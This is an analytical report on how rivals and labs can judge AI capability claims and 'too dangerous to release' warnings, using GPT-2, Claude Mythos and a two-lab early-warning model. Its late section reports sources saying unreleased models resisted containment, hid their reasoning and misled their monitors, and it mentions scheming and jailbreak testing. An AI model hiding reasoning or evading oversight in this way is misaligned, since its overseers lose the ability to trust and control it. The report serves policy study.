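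The rival still couldn't be sure that an AI model had found the flaw, because governments can also buy or steal flaws. Revealing twenty flaws in different programs would be more convincing than revealing one, but it would also help the rival more. Long adds that revealing a capability in a crisis may help only briefly, since the rival can back down, fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later.

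Private companies can take the choice away from governments. According to *The Deferral Trap*, from the Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise, Anthropic gave its partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could strengthen their defenses before less careful developers had similar models. An intelligence agency that was secretly using some of the flaws the partners found would have preferred Anthropic not to share the model, because no government can use a flaw against the partners once they have fixed it.

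Holmes (2020), reviewing an article by Green and Long in *Article Review 145*, recommends revealing what a weapon can do and hiding how it does it. Holmes also notes that a weapon may perform badly in war if secrecy keeps its users from practicing with it. States can go further and lie about how a weapon works. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe how the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding it false technical details. A rival that sees a convincing AI demonstration should therefore be wary of the explanation that comes with it.

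### When rivals treat a company's AI as national power

A foreign government may see a private company's announcement as a sign of a state's strength. In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the company now called Google DeepMind, beat the world's best players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's capabilities to the power of the American state, according to a 2025 study by Xiao that Patell and Guest quote. Xiao concluded that the researchers saw the abilities of private firms "as an extension of state capabilities".

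AlphaGo's matches were excellent evidence of what DeepMind could do, because anyone could follow the moves, but much weaker evidence about the United States government. DeepMind was based in London, although an American company owned it, and nobody had shown that the program could help an army. The researchers' writings don't establish what China's leaders believed or how they responded.

A rival can still reasonably treat a company's model as a threat from the company's government. Suppose Beijing is 90% sure that an American lab has a powerful hacking model, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the US government could use it if it exists. Beijing would then see a 45% chance that the US government has a powerful hacking model it could use. If Washington gained more control over the lab and the 50% became 90%, that overall chance would rise to 81%, even though the model hadn't improved.

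American policy in 2026 gave rivals some reason to raise that second number. The Pentagon had already given contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that an executive order on 2 June asked companies to submit models for safety testing 30 days before general release. Three days later, a directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. OpenAI also restricted its release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request.

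But the same events show that the companies and the government have separate interests. The testing was voluntary, and lobbying had reportedly shortened it from 90 days to 30. Some experts saw the directive as a response to the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic. A foreign analyst who treated every American lab as part of the state would overestimate what the government could use.

A lab's boast to investors can alarm a foreign military even if the lab's own government had no part in it and doesn't believe it. That government could deny having access to the lab's model, but the denial would be cheap talk, since a government secretly using it would say the same.

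## Claims that a model is too dangerous to release

A lab that says its new model is too dangerous to release also implies that it has a lead, because only an unusually capable model could be that dangerous. The warning can therefore alarm rivals, as a boast can. Investors may notice mainly the implied lead, so a lab without such a model has a reason to give the same warning.

Beta also has to work out why Alpha is holding the model back. Even if the model is as capable and dangerous as Alpha says, Alpha's real reason may be that it can't afford to run it for the public. Believing a false warning could also hurt Beta, since it may slow down to make its own models safer while Alpha carries on.

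### Warnings between two labs

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, examines how this suspicion can delay action on AI risks. In the model, two competing labs each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show the other its warning evidence.

One result is a "hysteresis trap", named after the tendency of some systems to stay in their old state after conditions change. Labs are afraid of losing their place in the race, so they set the level of risk at which they would act too high, and even a compelling warning doesn't get them to act together. Suppose each of two labs can do a safety project that lowers its payoff by 2 and prevents an accident that would lower it by 20. If both did the project, each would gain whenever the chance of an accident was above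 10%. But a lab that does it alone also falls behind, which lowers its payoff by another 6, so it won't start until the chance is above 40%. At 30%, neither lab will act alone, even though both would gain from acting together.

A lab that shares only its most alarming evidence to make a warning more persuasive can undermine trust in everything it shares. Suppose Beta thinks there is a 50% chance that Alpha's model is dangerous. A test gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the model is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. If Alpha runs one test and reports an alarming result, Beta's estimate rises to 75%. Now suppose Beta knows that Alpha runs ten independent tests and reports one alarming result if it gets any. Beta's estimate should rise to only 53%, because even a safe model would produce at least one alarming result 89% of the time.

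The paper also finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. Suppose Alpha gains 4 from a false warning if Beta slows down, but loses 6 if Beta runs its own tests in time and finds nothing. Alpha does better by being honest if Beta has more than a 40% chance of testing in time.

If one lab, Alpha, is far ahead when it warns that its model is too dangerous to release, another lab, Beta, may need a model about as capable to repeat Alpha's tests. The lab that discovers a new danger can therefore be the hardest to believe. By the time Beta can almost check the warning itself, believing Alpha saves it little time. Alpha could avoid this problem by letting Beta or an independent evaluator test Alpha's model.

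An agreed way of scoring evidence would also make it harder for a lab to pick its most alarming results. The paper proposes a simplified scoring procedure based on a published safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. That safety case deals with scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

### What a lab gives up by waiting

Holding back a model costs a lab sales, but that cost is evidence of capability only if a lab with a weaker model would lose more or gain less by doing the same.

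A lab with an ordinary model usually loses less by withholding it than a lab with an exceptional model does. Suppose that being thought to have a dangerously capable model is worth 4 to any lab, and that selling the model would earn 10 for a lab with an exceptional one and 1 for a lab with an ordinary one. Withholding then leaves the strong lab 6 worse off and the weak lab 3 better off. This reverses the single-crossing condition, which requires the signal to be less costly for the strong lab, so observers shouldn't treat withholding by itself as evidence of a strong model.

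Beta learns more from a lab's decision to withhold a model if outsiders have already tested the model and found it exceptional. In the example, a lab that withheld such a model would have to expect other losses of more than 6 from releasing it. It might fear blame for a cyberattack or a very large computing bill. Withholding can therefore show that a lab takes a danger seriously, but only after other evidence has shown that the model is strong and Beta has ruled out more ordinary reasons for the delay.

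Giving selected outsiders access to a model is a better signal of its capability than withholding it from everyone. If a weak lab let fifty companies try its supposedly dangerous model, they would soon discover that the lab had exaggerated.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent passages of text, but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a version less than a tenth of the size immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

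OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it gave up little or no revenue by delaying the model's release. Outsiders could nearly verify its capability claims because it had described how it built the model. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates released a copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

The copy of GPT-2 showed that the model was real and that others could build it, but not whether it was dangerous. The lack of visible misuse suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger, although machine-written spam is hard to detect. Critics have cited a pattern ever since. Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026) accuses labs of repeating "scare, hype, release" for seven years.

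### What outsiders found in Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard about Claude Mythos by accident. In March 2026, Anthropic left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in hacking.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give access to Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners were supposed to use the model for defensive security work, but they included Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI. A lab with a weak model would be unlikely to let a competitor use it.

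Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It couldn't safely describe unfixed flaws, so for many of them it published only cryptographic hashes, which will let it prove later that it had the details in April.

Many outsiders still had to judge the claim without trying the model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the case for the restriction. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted an expert who suspected the announcement was overhyped. The expert accepted some of the results but objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and didn't know what role people had played in finding the flaws.

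*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, soon provided independent evidence. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one.

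In June, the research organization Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic had claimed a leap both in finding flaws and in exploiting them (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Epoch AI treated the two skills separately.

| | Exploiting flaws | Finding flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | About 15 benchmarks combined into one index | Serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations |
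| Result | About 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months | 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May |
| Main doubt | Some scores come from the labs themselves | Organizations also spent much more on looking for flaws |
| Epoch AI's conclusion | A major advance | Very capable, but the improvement over earlier models is unclear |

Some evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the tools the project had already used. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws comes more from raising fewer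 false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

Epoch AI also explains why some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Testers had run some benchmarks on an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. Other benchmarks were too easy for both models to show the difference. Rivals can therefore underestimate a lab's model even when they can see its published scores.

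Anthropic's warning passes most of these checks. The company did have a model with exceptional hacking skills, though it may have overstated how much better the model was at finding flaws. Even if Anthropic was right about the model's skills, it could also have had other reasons to restrict it.

### Danger, cost or publicity

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos*, Anthropic wrote in leaked drafts that Claude Mythos was "very expensive for us to serve" and that it wanted to make the model much more efficient before any general release. After using up their credits, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8.

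If computing power was scarce, the restriction may have cost Anthropic almost nothing. Suppose its computers were fully occupied, and a Mythos token took five times as much computing as an Opus token and sold for five times the price. Selling a million Mythos tokens would then have meant selling five million fewer Opus tokens, leaving total revenue unchanged.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the restriction began, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic was still short of computing power, and said in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that subscription plans would include the model for two weeks, then drop it until there was enough capacity to restore it. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* reported a theory that Anthropic's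 large new computing deals had made the June launch possible.

But the cost of serving the model doesn't explain how Anthropic chose its customers. A company short of computing power can raise its price or limit how much each customer uses, but a shortage gives it no reason to prefer organizations that maintain critical software. Cost also doesn't explain why, in June, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone with its hacking abilities blocked and kept Claude Mythos 5, without those blocks, for selected partners. The two are the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted, and Anthropic charged the same for both. This is the best evidence that danger was a real reason for the restriction, though cost might have delayed a general launch anyway.

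Anthropic had another commercial reason to be careful. Competitors can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Fable 5 has safeguards against this too, and a restricted release makes it even harder.

Anthropic attributed the June launch to better safeguards. Fable 5 passes requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would reliably get around the safeguards, and didn't find one, but the AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

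On 12 June Anthropic disabled both models on the US government's order. *Fable’s return and fallout* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added further protections against a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers had identified. Rivals shouldn't treat the suspension as a signal from Anthropic, because Anthropic didn't choose it. But the episode suggests that the danger was real and that Anthropic may have launched the models too early.

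Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its share offering. The revenue lost by waiting was also small enough for publicity to make up. Suppose a model would earn 10 over a year, and its reputation for danger is worth 4. A nine-week delay loses only about 1.7, or less if customers buy the lab's older models in the meantime, so a lab could profit from the delay even if it saw no danger.

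Anthropic may not have known in April that the delay would be so short. It said then that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but eventually wanted customers to use models of that class at scale. Rivals could therefore expect Anthropic to sell such models later, once it had the safeguards.

### Warning or marketing in November 2026

The November reports about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI raise the same question about a different danger. Anthropic's main fear about Mythos Preview was that hackers would misuse it, and a lab that gives this warning is also praising its product. Mills's sources said that the newest models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They also said researchers had seen the most advanced ones hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. A business that wants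 reliable software would see such behavior as a defect.

The people who spoke to Mills also criticized their own companies. Some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and some thought the labs should stop training new models. Neither view would help sell a product. Anthropic and OpenAI are close competitors, so each can probably compare the other's warnings with what it sees in its own models, a check recommended under the early warning model. Some of the danger has also reached people outside the labs. Mills attributes several serious incidents to unreleased models, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

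However, the sources were anonymous, so they would face little penalty for exaggerating. Anthropic's shares had been due to start trading five days before the story appeared, and employees who own shares gain if investors think the company is far ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI also both benefit from making their models sound powerful, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from an outsider. In *“模型太强而不敢发布”？*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 刘 (2026) asked whether the reports were a warning or marketing, and noted that some of the public saw them as self-praise that AI companies keep repeating.

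The claim that the models are powerful has good support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof shows that the model is exceptionally good at mathematics, but outsiders will need other evidence to judge whether it is hard to control.

| What outsiders could observe | More likely if the warning is sincere | More likely if it is mainly marketing |
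|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | The labs keep waiting even when competitors start taking their customers | The labs launch the models soon after the publicity |
| What changes before launch | Independent testers find that new safeguards work | Only the price or the supply of computing power changes |
| Who gets early access | Evaluators who are free to publish bad results | Mostly large customers |
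| Use inside the lab | The lab restricts its own staff's use or delays training | The lab uses the model as freely as any other |
| Independent tests of control | The models evade monitoring more than those on sale do | The models behave much like those on sale |

Independent tests would be the most informative, because a lab's schedule has many possible causes. A lab could delay a model for a long time because it is too expensive to run, or launch one quickly because the lab has solved the problem, as Anthropic said it had with Fable 5. Anthropic's delay to pretraining for security reasons is some evidence of sincerity, but rivals would need to know how long the delay lasted to judge how much Anthropic gave up.

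Regular measurements would help outsiders check claims about capability. 刘 reports that OpenAI's newly published perplexity figures run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that breakthroughs in cybersecurity and mathematics appear below 0.8. Perplexity can't be less than 1, so these figures must be on another scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. They also don't measure whether anyone can control a model.

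An honest lab caught in the hysteresis trap would keep training and using a model it calls dangerous, because it would fear falling behind if it stopped alone. Continuing therefore does not prove that the lab's warning is insincere. Rivals could learn more from what the lab does when they agree to stop too, because an honest lab would then have much less reason to continue.
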